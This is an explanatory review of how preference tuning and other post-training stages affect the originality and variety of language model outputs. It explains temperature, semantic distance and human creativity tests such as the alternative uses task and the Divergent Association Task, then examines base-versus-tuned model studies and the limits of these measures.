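# Measuring whether preference tuning reduces the originality of language model outputs

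## What would it mean for tuning to make a model less original?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word that could come next. It can produce writing of any length by repeatedly choosing one of these, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers first train the model on a very large body of existing text, then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people like.

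Many researchers report that models give more uniform answers after tuning than before it. More uniform answers aren't necessarily less original, because a model can repeat a very unusual answer or give many different answers that most people would have thought of. Before researchers can measure a loss of originality, they have to decide which part of tuning they mean and what to compare the answers with. They also need a test that works on language models, which is harder to find than they might expect.

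### The stages of training

The first phase yields a base model, which has learned only to continue text. If a user asks a base model for uses of a brick, it may list some, or it may carry on with further questions, as though the prompt came from an exam paper. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published every stage of training, so they are unusually useful for studying the effects of tuning. The base model was first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of general text, then on a further 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. A base model's training text can therefore already contain the kind of material used in tuning, which makes the base model a less clean baseline than "before tuning" suggests.

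Tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect instructions paired with good answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) explain in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that the objective is fully met only when the model puts all its probability on the one target answer. Training on many varied examples normally keeps the model from reaching that extreme, but the objective does not favour keeping other good answers available.

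Preference tuning trains a language model on judgments of which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how well people will like an answer. They then adjust the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but trains the language model directly on the judged answers, without a separate reward model. With either method, the ideal result is the starting model with its probabilities shifted towards better-liked answers.

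Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that checks, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code passes its tests.

The order of the stages varies. The main Olmo 3 models went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, while a variant called RL-Zero went straight from the base model to RLVR. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon began with SFT, continued with RLVR on reasoning and coding, and left RLHF until last because preference-based rewards are the easiest for a model to learn to game. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, three of which received SFT after reinforcement learning. Comparing a base model with a finished chat model therefore measures the combined effect of all the stages in between, and cannot by itself show that preference tuning caused a loss of originality.

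Tuning is also meant to narrow a model's outputs to some extent. Dierking and colleagues point out that developers tune a model to make good answers reliable and bad ones rare. Tuning can also remove legitimate alternatives, so a drop in variety is not evidence of harm until someone has checked which answers disappeared.

### Sampling and temperature

A model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a question. Each run samples one answer from that distribution, token by token, so two runs of the same prompt can differ.

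A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the only possible next words after "You can use a brick to" are "build", "hold" and "grind", with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1 these probabilities don't change. At temperature 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the model rarely picks "grind". At temperature 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so it picks "grind" nearly one time in five.

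Any measurement of variety therefore applies only to the temperature at which the model was sampled. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) sampled every Olmo 3 model it tested at temperature 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, so that a difference in temperature would not be mistaken for an effect of training. This precaution is not always possible. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature a user sets. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* page also lists the setting as unsupported on Claude Opus 5.

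### Novelty and appropriateness

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), psychologists' standard definition requires a creative product to be both new and valuable in some way, such as by being useful, effective, or appropriate to the task. Kant noted in 1790 that there can be "original nonsense". *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* repeats the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick's example that 7,363,474 is an original answer to the question of how much 12 and 12 make, but not a creative one. So a high temperature can make a model's output less predictable, but that alone doesn't make the output creative.

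Experiments with temperature support this. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues had one model write stories from the same prompt at different temperatures. Temperature had a weak positive correlation with novelty and a moderate one with incoherence. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) scored originality and quality together on three writing and problem-solving tasks. The combined score first rose with temperature as the text became more original, then fell as quality declined. The temperature at which the score peaked varied by task.

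Appropriateness is the harder half of the definition to apply, because people have to judge it and their judgments change. The painter Ernest Meissonier won prizes and prestigious commissions while van Gogh died unknown, and critics have since reversed both verdicts. Some philosophers would drop the requirement of value altogether, but it is hard to study tuning without it, because counting unusual answers regardless of whether they make sense would rank a broken model above a working one.

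### Original compared with what?

Novelty can only be judged against a point of reference. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in all of history. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. It argues that newness in all of history is nearly impossible to establish, whereas newness relative to a model's own past answers requires only a record of those answers. In practice, researchers use three comparison sets.

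One way to judge originality is to compare an answer with the answers people give. For example, a psychologist asks a group of people to list uses for a brick and gives credit for uses that few of them thought of. The rating instructions in *Exposure to nature versus relaxation during lunch breaks and recovery from work*, the plan for a study of office workers, describe creative ideas as ones that occur infrequently in a sample and stray from obvious uses such as building a house.

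Researchers can also measure originality against existing text, by searching a large collection of documents for the phrases a model has written and counting those that do not occur. But new phrases are not necessarily creative. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), about 91% of the expressions that scored high on this kind of novelty were not judged creative. The choice of collection also matters. Earlier work by Lu and colleagues found that RLHF lowered a model's originality against a large body of internet text. *Measuring LLM Novelty* compared OLMo-7B with its tuned version, using the models' training text as the collection, and did not find the same drop. It gives the difference in collections as a possible reason.

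The remaining comparison set is the same model's answers on other runs. An answer is unusual in this sense if the model rarely gives it.

The same answer can score high for originality on one comparison and low on another. For example, few people today would propose heating a brick to warm a bed, but old books mention it because households once did it, and a model might propose it every time.

### One answer and many answers

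Originality is a property of a single answer, measured against a stated comparison set, while variety across samples is how much a model's answers differ when the same prompt is run many times. The two can differ widely. Suppose 100 people have each listed some uses for a brick, and two models then answer the same question ten times each, giving one use per run.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
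| Answers (in brackets, how many of the 100 people listed the same use) | build a wall (80), hold a door open (50), weigh down papers (45), prop up a shelf (35), edge a flower bed (30), break a window (30), line a fire pit (25), stand on it (20), hold down a tarpaulin (20), lift it for exercise (15) | grind it into pigment (2), eight times; heat it to warm a bed (4), twice |
| Average number of people who listed the same use | 35 | 2.4 |
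| Different uses | 10 | 2 |
| Pairs of answers that differ | 45 of 45 | 16 of 45 |

If A is a model before tuning and B is the same model afterwards, tuning has made the typical answer far more original compared with what people say, but has removed most of the variety. If B came first, both effects are reversed. All the answers are workable, so appropriateness doesn't explain the difference.

Which change counts as a loss depends on how the model is used. B is the better choice for someone who asks once and wants a surprise, but not for someone who needs ten ideas. If a thousand people each asked B the question, about eight hundred would get the same idea about pigment.

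Real models can behave rather like B. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) gave many models the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. The top scorer, a version of GPT-5, included the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Any one of those lists looks inventive, and a reader would notice the repetition only by comparing them. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on marketing ideas, notes that a model can produce one striking response and still be a weak creative partner.

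### Measuring distance in meaning

The table treats two answers as either the same or different. That is crude, since holding a door open and weighing down papers are both ways of using a brick's weight. Researchers therefore turn texts into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, computed by a model trained for the purpose, that places texts with similar meanings close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let these be invented embeddings of three of the answers:

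- hold a door open: (3, 4)
- weigh down papers: (4, 3)
- grind it into pigment: (4, −3)

Each list can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, and cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. Computing it means multiplying the lists number by number, adding the results, and dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths. All three arrows here have length 5, so the similarity between the door and the papers is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Semantic distance is one minus the similarity, which gives 0.04 for this pair. For the door and the pigment, the products add up to 0, so the similarity is 0 and the distance is 1. The distance between the papers and the pigment is 0.72.

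The average of the three distances, about 0.59, measures variety. Counting distinct answers would have put these at maximum variety, because no two are identical. Averaging the distances from a single answer to a comparison set can measure originality. Albalak and colleagues use both averages but treat them as separate measures, because a model's answers can spread out around the same familiar centre without moving away from it.

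Distance in meaning doesn't show whether an output makes sense. A random string of words may be far from every sensible answer, so anyone who uses the measure needs a separate check on appropriateness.

### Whether the test works on a model

Tang and Kejriwal (2024) recount in *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* that psychologists developed most creativity tests for people, and that researchers then gave the tests to language models because they had proved useful with people. That usefulness does not establish the tests' construct validity for language models. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait it is said to measure in the population that takes it.

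The last clause of that definition is important here because a test score is usually indirect evidence. Psychologists can use digit recall as evidence of a person's intelligence because working memory limits how well people think. Schapiro and colleagues note that the same task would be a poor intelligence test for a computer, because working memory is not what limits a machine. They make a similar case against the DAT, whose score is the average semantic distance between the nouns, multiplied by 100. A simple program that does nothing but select words by their embedding distances scored 94.1, while people averaged 78.4 and language models 81.1. The higher score doesn't make the program more creative than people, because it gets that score by a method people cannot use. A language model might use yet another method.

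To validate a creativity test for models, researchers have to show that models with higher scores also produce work that is independently judged more creative. Schapiro and colleagues add a stricter condition, that the scores should predict something beyond general ability, since more capable models tend to do better on many kinds of test.

Tuning teaches a model to follow instructions, which creativity tests also require. A base model may do badly because it strays from the task, in which case its score will rise after tuning even if its ideas have become less original.

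## How do creativity tests measure originality in people?

Most of the creativity tests that researchers give to language models measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied and novel answers to an open-ended problem. The American psychologist J. P. Guilford developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s and contrasted it with convergent thinking, the ability to find the single best answer. Divergent thinking appealed to researchers because they could quantify it and separate it from other abilities, and measuring it became the dominant way to assess creativity (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026, *Beyond Divergent Creativity*). Researchers using these tests treat a few minutes of list-making, rather than a person's novels or inventions, as a sign of what that person could do elsewhere.

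### The alternative uses task

The best known of these tests is the alternative uses task (AUT), which researchers usually trace to Guilford's 1967 work. The tester names a common object, and people list as many uses for it as they can before time runs out. In *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) told students they were taking a creativity test and asked for "as many (and varied) uses as you can". The students had two minutes for each of five objects: a brick, a paper clip, a newspaper, an ice tray and a rubber band.

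The wording and time limit vary between studies. *The rhythmic mind* asked for "creative and unusual" uses of a brick and allowed three minutes. *Assessing creativity independently of language* allowed 90 seconds per object, and *Exploring the effect of microdosing psychedelics on creativity* allowed five minutes. *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* pooled earlier experiments and found that people perform more creatively when they have more time.

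Psychologists usually give the list four scores. Someone might answer, for example, "build a wall", "build a shed", "stop a door from slamming shut when it is windy" and "grind it into pigment".

- Fluency is the number of acceptable uses, here four. Guilford's rule was that a use "should be possible for the object", so emailing the brick to a friend would not count.
- Flexibility is the number of different categories, here three, because the wall and the shed are both building.
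- Elaboration is the amount of detail. Under the scoring rules in the microdosing study, the door answer earns one point for stopping the door and another for mentioning the wind.
- Originality is how unusual the uses are. Psychologists have scored it in several ways, which can rank the same answers differently.

The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking (1966) apply similar scores to a wider set of tasks. The verbal tests include imagining the consequences of an improbable event, and the figural tests include completing unfinished drawings. In *Rejoinder*, Silvia, Winterstein and Willse (2008) cite a correlation of only .36 between the verbal and figural tests, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. They conclude that nobody should treat the two as interchangeable.

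### Four ways to score originality

The table shows scores for four answers about a brick. The first three come from the imaginary survey of 100 people in the previous section, and the last is an impossible answer that none of them gave. The human ratings and semantic distances are invented for illustration.

| Answer | People who gave it (of 100) | Rarity points (0 to 3) | Human rating (1 to 5) | Semantic distance from "brick" |
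|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold a door open | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| heat it to warm a bed | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.65 |
| grind it into pigment | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| email it to a friend | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 |

The oldest approach counts how many people in a reference group gave the same answer. The table uses Olson and colleagues' scoring rule, which gives no points for a use that more than 10% of the sample gave, one point for 3 to 10%, two for 1 to 3%, and three for under 1%. Other researchers use different cutoffs. *The rhythmic mind* gave one point for 2 to 5% and two for under 2%, so warming a bed and making pigment would get the same score.

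Scoring originality by frequency still requires judgment. Silvia and colleagues point out that someone must decide whether a brick path is the same use as a brick sidewalk, and which bizarre answers to throw out. Unless someone throws it out, the answer about emailing a brick gets the highest score in the table. In the Olson study, two scorers' counts of how many uses each student listed correlated at .99 or more, but their agreement on originality, which they scored by frequency, ranged from .64 to .89.

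Alternatively, people can rate each idea directly. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, where trained raters give each idea 1 to 5 points based on how uncommon, remote from ordinary thinking and clever it is. A rater can reject the emailed brick at once, and can also score warming a bed higher than making pigment because it seems cleverer, even though more people thought of it.

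Rating ideas is slow and expensive, and raters become less reliable as they tire. They may also give most ideas similar scores. Domanti and colleagues used scores from two intensively trained raters who agreed closely, but who gave 94% of nearly 5,000 ideas a score of 2 out of 5. Such ratings can identify a few exceptional ideas, but they are little help in comparing the rest.

To avoid the expense, researchers began to measure originality by the semantic distance between the object and the use. In a real example from Domanti and colleagues, "shovel" and "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase" are 0.63 apart. The reasoning is that original ideas connect concepts that people don't usually connect.

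Semantic distance works better for ranking people, whose scores average over many answers, than for judging a single answer. Domanti and colleagues cite a correlation of .20 with human ratings. One reason is that common versions of the method ignore word order. Olson and colleagues note that using a pen to "record a break" is less original than using it to "break a record", although the words are the same. Distance also doesn't measure whether a use is possible, so the emailed brick again scores highest.

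The most recent approach trains a language model to predict human ratings. Organisciak and colleagues built Ocsai in 2023 by fine-tuning GPT-3 on 27,217 AUT answers and their human ratings. A researcher enters "brick" and "grind it into pigment", and Ocsai predicts the human rating on a scale from 1 to 5. Open Creativity Scoring, the project that hosts Ocsai, reports correlations with human raters of up to .81, close to the level of agreement between raters, and recommends it over semantic distance for new work. Those tests used answers that people gave in studies, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate scores for answers written in a different style, including a chatbot's.

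### Biases in the scores

Longer lists tend to contain more rare answers, so they earn higher originality scores. If one in ten of each person's answers earns a rarity point, someone who lists 5 uses will average half a point and someone who lists 20 will average two points, even though their answers are equally likely to be rare. Silvia and colleagues report a median correlation of .88 between fluency (the number of answers) and originality on the Torrance verbal tests, and argue that the two scores are effectively the same measurement. Defenders of the Torrance tests replied that creative people really do have more ideas. That may be true, but a score that depends on the length of the list can't test it.

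Researchers can reduce the problem by averaging the scores of a person's answers instead of adding them up. Silvia and colleagues prefer to score only each person's two best answers, and report that the resulting score correlates modestly, and occasionally negatively, with fluency. Another option is snapshot scoring, in which a rater gives the whole list one mark. Saretzki, Andrae and colleagues compared these approaches in *Investigation of response aggregation methods in divergent thinking assessments* because the choice changes how much fluency affects the originality score. The choice matters even more for chatbots, which can easily produce long lists. In the data that Domanti and colleagues used, ChatGPT-4o listed an average of 43.8 uses and students listed 15.6.

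Wordier answers also tend to score higher, at least with automatic scorers. Domanti and colleagues tested this on uses for a shoe and a fork, collected from 81 students and 81 separate ChatGPT-4o chats. Ocsai and other automatic scorers rated each full answer, then only its core idea. This method came from Arora and colleagues, who had reduced a model's description of a shoe filled with sand, pebbles and a tiny rake to "Portable Zen Garden".

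Ocsai rated the full answers at an average of 2.87 for ChatGPT and 2.70 for the more original half of the students. When it rated only the core ideas, without the detail, the averages were 2.77 and 2.80. The bias was much stronger when ChatGPT-4o did the rating. Removing the detail lowered its average for its own answers from 3.49 to 2.06, but lowered its average for the more original students only from 3.07 to 2.78.

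The change in ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because Domanti and colleagues chose the more original half of the students by their originality scores. Ocsai still rated ChatGPT's core ideas above those of the other half. The drop in ChatGPT's scores is more informative, although some of the deleted detail may have contributed to an idea's originality. The human raters saw only full answers, so the experiment can't show whether people have the same bias. If tuning makes a model's answers longer, an automatic scorer could give them higher originality scores even if the ideas haven't changed.

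Rarity also depends on who else took the test. Some scoring systems reward only answers that nobody else in the sample gave. If 2% of people think of a particular use, someone who gives it has an 83% chance of being the only one in a group of 10, but a 14% chance in a group of 100. The same person therefore looks less original in a larger study. Percentage cut-offs reduce this penalty, and the Torrance tests avoid it by using a threshold for originality that doesn't depend on sample size.

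However, a fixed standard can go out of date. Olson and colleagues note that opening a smartphone's card slot had become one of the most common uses for a paper clip, though it was rare a decade earlier. A person's background matters too, since a bricklayer may list different uses for a brick than a lawyer.

### The Divergent Association Task

Olson and colleagues designed the DAT to avoid several of these problems. Everyone gives the same number of answers, so nobody benefits from a longer list. Each answer is a single word, so elaboration can't affect the score. A computer calculates the score without comparing it to anyone else's.

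People have four minutes to name ten words that are as different from each other as possible, in all their meanings and uses. They may use only single nouns, with no proper nouns or technical terms, and they must think of the words themselves instead of looking around the room. Most finish in about a minute and a half. The program keeps the first seven valid words, which allows for spelling mistakes and words missing from its dictionary. Seven words form 21 pairs, and the score is

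DAT = (100 / 21) × Σ (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)),

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the embeddings of two of the words and the sum runs over all 21 pairs. The embeddings come from GloVe, a program that learned them from the text of billions of web pages by tracking which words occur near each other.

One participant's words were "bag", "bee", "burger", "feast", "office", "shoes" and "tree". These are the distances between them, multiplied by 100:

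| | bag | bee | burger | feast | office | shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bee | 77 | | | | | |
| burger | 74 | 76 | | | | |
| feast | 85 | 77 | 61 | | | |
| office | 81 | 90 | 86 | 92 | | |
| shoes | 50 | 86 | 86 | 89 | 79 | |
| tree | 73 | 59 | 86 | 73 | 78 | 80 |

The distances add up to 1,638, and dividing by 21 gives a score of 78, which is about average. Closely related pairs, such as bags and shoes, bees and trees, and burgers and feasts, lower the score. Another participant named seven words for the body and its parts and scored 50. A third chose "hippo", "jumper", "machinery", "prickle", "tickets", "tomato" and "violin" and scored 95. Scores can in theory range from 0 to 200 but almost never exceed 100. People who misunderstand the task and name opposites score badly, because opposites such as "day" and "night" occur in similar contexts.

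The DAT doesn't measure appropriateness, which is half of the standard definition of creativity, because a noun in a list of unrelated nouns can't be inappropriate in the way that a proposed use for a brick can be impossible. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that a high score might partly reflect loose or overinclusive thinking. Choosing rare words can also raise the score, and Nakajima and colleagues explain that GloVe tends to exaggerate the distances between them. In McGill University's *Measuring creativity, one word at a time*, Olson said that the task measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity".

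### Do the scores predict creative work?

The case for the DAT as a measure of human creativity depends partly on two correlations. People who do well on the DAT tend to do well on the AUT (a correlation of about .32 to .51), and people who do well on tests like the AUT tend to report more creative achievements (about .17 to .22). Schapiro and colleagues, who give these figures, consider this modest support.

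The figures for the DAT and the AUT come from Olson and colleagues. The .51 at the top of the range is a correlation with flexibility, and the correlation with originality was .50. Both come from 57 students whom the researchers selected by hand from a group of 141 because these students seemed to have followed the instructions without using a special strategy. Without that selection, the correlations fell to .34 and .32. A second group of about 225 students, with no hand selection, gave almost the same results, .35 and .32. In a larger online study, where people named just one use for each of two objects and human raters judged their originality, the correlation was .13. Olson and colleagues attribute the drop to the lower precision of such a short test. About .3 seems the safest figure for the full AUT, since two groups gave similar results without hand selection.

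Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, correlated test scores with creative achievement. Kim found a correlation of .22 in 2008, and Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues later found .17 in *Divergent Thinking and Creative Achievement*. Schapiro and colleagues present both as results for the AUT, but the meta-analyses cover divergent-thinking tests in general, including the Torrance tests, so the correlation for the AUT alone could be higher or lower. Squaring the correlations shows that test scores account for only about 3 to 5% of the differences between people in creative achievement.

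Creative achievement is hard to measure. A common measure, the Creative Achievement Questionnaire, is a checklist on which people report their own accomplishments in ten domains, such as the visual arts (Yörük, 2022). Someone can have plenty of ideas but little to report because they lacked training, money or time.

The DAT's correlation with the AUT and the AUT's correlation with achievement don't together show that the DAT predicts achievement. If the AUT accounted for the whole connection, the expected correlation between DAT scores and achievement would be the product of the two, which is between .05 (.32 × .17) and .11 (.51 × .22). But the DAT and achievement could also be related in ways that don't involve the AUT. Even with the higher figures, the correlation between them could mathematically be anywhere from −.73 to .95. Only a study that measures DAT scores and achievement in the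 same people can show whether one predicts the other.

Defenders of these tests reply that modest correlations are normal for a few minutes of testing. In Olson and colleagues' second group of students, the DAT correlated at .23 with a test in which people find a word that links two others, while AUT originality correlated with the same test at only .09. Intelligence tests don't predict creative achievement any better, with a correlation of about .16 across 30 studies. Silvia and colleagues suspect that measurement error makes the effects of divergent thinking look smaller than they are. They also argue that a test's validity rests on accumulated evidence, so one weak result doesn't disqualify it.

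Measurement error probably explains some, but not most, of the weakness of the correlation between divergent-thinking scores and creative achievement. To correct for error, psychologists divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. They can estimate a test's reliability by correlating its scores on two occasions. This correlation was .73 over two weeks for the DAT, and Olson and colleagues cite .61 to .70 over a month for the AUT when people rate the answers. If the divergent-thinking test has a reliability of .65 and the achievement checklist is perfectly reliable, Kim's correlation of .22 rises to .27. If the checklist's reliability is .8, it rises to about .31, which still leaves most of the differences in achievement unexplained.

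General intelligence may account for part of the differences in people's divergent thinking scores. Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, found a correlation of .25 between the two across 112 studies. That is low enough for divergent thinking to be a separate ability, but researchers still need to control for intelligence before attributing a result to creativity.

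Silvia and colleagues blamed poor scoring for the weak evidence that creativity tests work. In a 2008 commentary on their work, the psychologist Baer offered a different explanation. He thinks the general creative ability the tests are meant to measure, one that applies in every field, doesn't exist. When he had people judge many kinds of creative products, he found little correlation between the ratings for different kinds. If a good poet is no more likely than anyone else to make good collages, improving how researchers score uses for a brick won't produce a test that predicts both.

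All these correlations compare different people, whereas a study of tuning compares the same model before and after training. A test that ranks people reasonably well can still mislead when something else about the test-taker changes, such as how closely they follow the instructions. In pilot tests of the DAT, many people looked around the room for words and scored lower, because the names of objects on a desk tend to be related in meaning. Olson and colleagues therefore added a rule against doing this.

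## Do word-association tests detect what tuning does?

Giving the DAT to the same model before and after tuning can show whether the test detects a loss of originality. Schapiro and colleagues did this with five small open models: two Llama models from Meta, Qwen2.5 from Alibaba, Mistral 7B from Mistral AI and Gemma 2 from Google. They worded the task as a text to complete for the base models, and collected 40 lists of ten words from each model at temperature 1.0.

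| Model | DAT score: base | DAT score: tuned | Different words: base | Different words: tuned | Most repeated word: base | Most repeated word: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 84.0 | 341 | 13 | food (3 of 40 lists) | basket (40) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 87.6 | 331 | 236 | car (3) | fjord (19) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 76.1 | 298 | 120 | book (7) | ocean (33) |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2 | 81.2 | 351 | 15 | dog (5) | apple (40) |
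| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 | 77.9 | 159 | 99 | cat (11) | silence (35) |
| Average | 77.4 | 81.4 | 296 | 97 | | |

Tuning slightly raised these models' creativity scores, but it also cut the number of different words they used by about two-thirds. The DAT doesn't detect this drop because it compares the words within each list and never compares one list with another. The tuned Llama 3.2 3B used only 13 different words in 40 lists, so its lists were nearly identical, yet each one scored well.

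The fall in variety is better supported than the rise in scores. All five models used fewer different words after tuning, but Qwen2.5's score went down, and Gemma 2 accounts for more than half of the total gain. Without Gemma 2, the average gain is 1.8 points. By a paired t-test, if tuning had no effect on scores, an average change at least as large as the one in the table would occur about 19% of the time. For the number of different words, the figure is about 3%.

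Better instruction-following could also explain some of the rise in scores. In ordinary text, the items in a list usually belong together, so a base model may follow "cat" with "dog" whatever the instructions.

The two largest drops in variety, for Mistral and Llama 3.2 3B, need checking. The tuned Mistral model's scores barely varied across 120 lists at temperatures from 1.0 to 2.0 (the standard error of their average was 0.01). A temperature of 2.0 should make a small model's output much more erratic, so the service that ran the model may not have applied the setting. Without these two models, the average number of different words still falls from 263 to 152.

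Even if the drop is real, the tuned models are finished releases, so the comparison can't show that preference tuning caused it.

Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, isolated a different stage, RLVR. They trained three Qwen3 models on a version of Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue that links several words on a board and the others guess those words. The models had already been tuned, so the experiment measures the effect of extra RLVR. They collected 100 DAT lists (1,000 words) from each model before and after this training.

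| Qwen3 model | Different words: before | Different words: after | Average distance: before | Average distance: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 201 | 101 | 0.552 | 0.542 |
| 4B | 158 | 106 | 0.538 | 0.528 |
| 8B | 259 | 283 | 0.584 | 0.589 |

The smallest model's vocabulary shrank by half, but the average distance within its lists fell by less than 2%. This training used RLVR without preference tuning, so preference tuning isn't the only stage that can shrink a model's vocabulary. RLVR doesn't always shrink it, since the largest model's vocabulary grew slightly.

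Tuned models with similar DAT scores can also differ greatly in the variety of words they use. Command R+, a tuned model from Cohere, ranked 14th of the 55 models that Schapiro and colleagues tested and used 351 different words in 40 lists. GPT-5.4 ranked first and used 98.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared base and tuned models in two conditions. Each model gave 200 separate answers to a question in one condition and wrote lists of 20 answers in the other. The title suggests that a tuned model may be able to describe a range of answers without producing that range over separate runs, which the DAT does not measure because it scores only a list.

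### High scores without creativity

A high DAT score doesn't require creativity. Nakajima and colleagues compared 15 tuned models with a program that picks nouns at random from WordNet, a database of English words. They measured the distance between words with SBERT, an embedding model that is less affected by rare words than GloVe, which is normally used for the DAT. No model beat the random nouns at any temperature. Random nouns score well because most pairs of nouns in a large dictionary are barely related.

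Nakajima and colleagues also replaced the usual instructions with a request to maximise the DAT score, and most models then scored higher. A model's score therefore depends partly on how it interprets the request, which tuning also alters.

The simple program that outscored both people and language models in Schapiro and colleagues' study is similarly mechanical. It starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds the noun with the lowest average similarity to those it has chosen. The human scores aren't strictly comparable with the others, because the researchers averaged the program's and the models' scores over three embeddings but had only GloVe scores for people.

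A language model might have learned a similar procedure or memorised a list of unrelated words, neither of which would help it write an original story.

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, tested whether higher DAT scores carry over to other tasks. They modified six tuned models in two ways. One method strengthened the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that seemed to matter more for prompts such as "Surprise me" than for prompts such as "Be precise". The other, activation steering, measured how a model's internal activity differed between high-scoring and low-scoring DAT lists, then added that difference to the model's activity as it wrote.

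Both methods raised the models' average DAT score to about the 94th percentile of people. The researchers then had 720 people rate the models' uses for everyday objects and ideas for game show challenges. Strengthening the weights made these answers more original on average, but activation steering did not reliably do so. A model's DAT score can therefore rise without people finding its answers more original.

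Strengthening the weights also made the models repeat themselves less, but in the five pairs of base and tuned models, higher average scores came with more repetition. A rise in the DAT score therefore doesn't show whether variety has increased or decreased.

### The Remote Associates Test and association chains

The Remote Associates Test (RAT), which Mednick developed in the 1960s, gives people three words and asks for a fourth that links them. For "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese". Some items are much harder than others. According to *Analysis of English free association network reveals mechanisms of efficient solution* (2020), 96% of people solve the "cheese" item within 15 seconds, but only 18% find "road" for "test", "runner" and "map".

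The RAT measures convergent thinking. Each item has one accepted answer, so the test can't penalise a loss of variety. In the Codenames experiment, RAT accuracy rose slightly in all three models, including the two whose DAT vocabulary shrank. The 4B model's accuracy rose from 11.4% to 12.6%, while its DAT vocabulary shrank by a third.

In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested base models on the RAT by measuring the probability they assigned to each candidate answer. For "rocking", "wheel" and "high", the base models rated "rock" as more probable than the correct answer, "chair", apparently because "rock" repeats part of the question. The tuned version of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, gave "chair" a higher probability and improved on most of the other items the researchers examined. Better instruction-following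 could explain this improvement without any change in creativity.

The same study used a variant of the DAT in which a model picks the three most different words from a list of ten. Tuning made little difference to OLMo 2's performance, but this isn't evidence that the model kept its ability, because the models performed at about chance and had almost no room to get worse. There are 120 ways to choose three words from ten, and the models gave the ten most varied choices roughly 10/120 of the total probability, as random guessing would.

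RAT results also vary widely between studies. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did surprisingly poorly. Schapiro and colleagues later recorded scores of 80% for a version of GPT-3.5 and 93% for GPT-4 Turbo on 30 items. The studies used different prompts and model versions, so the gap can't be attributed to progress alone.

Qiu and Hu (2025), in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, introduced a test of free association called PACE, for Parallel Association Chain Evaluation. A model receives a starting word, names three associated words, and extends each into a chain of 20 words in which every word should follow from the one before. One such chain begins "rock", "stone", "pebble", "beach", "sand", "hourglass", "time". The score for a chain of L words is

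PACE = (1 / (L − 1)) × Σᵢ [(1 / (i − 1)) × Σⱼ (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ))],

where i runs from 2 to L and j runs over the words before wᵢ. In other words, the researchers find each word's average distance from all the earlier words, then average the results. A chain that stays with kinds of stone scores low, while one that wanders from stones to clocks scores higher.

PACE has two weaknesses as a test of what tuning does. First, it rewards following instructions. Qiu and Hu found that weaker models kept returning to the starting word instead of building on the previous one, which would tend to keep the chain close to where it started. Second, Qiu and Hu ran nearly all the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. At that setting, repeated runs of a prompt give essentially the same chain, so PACE can't measure variety across samples.

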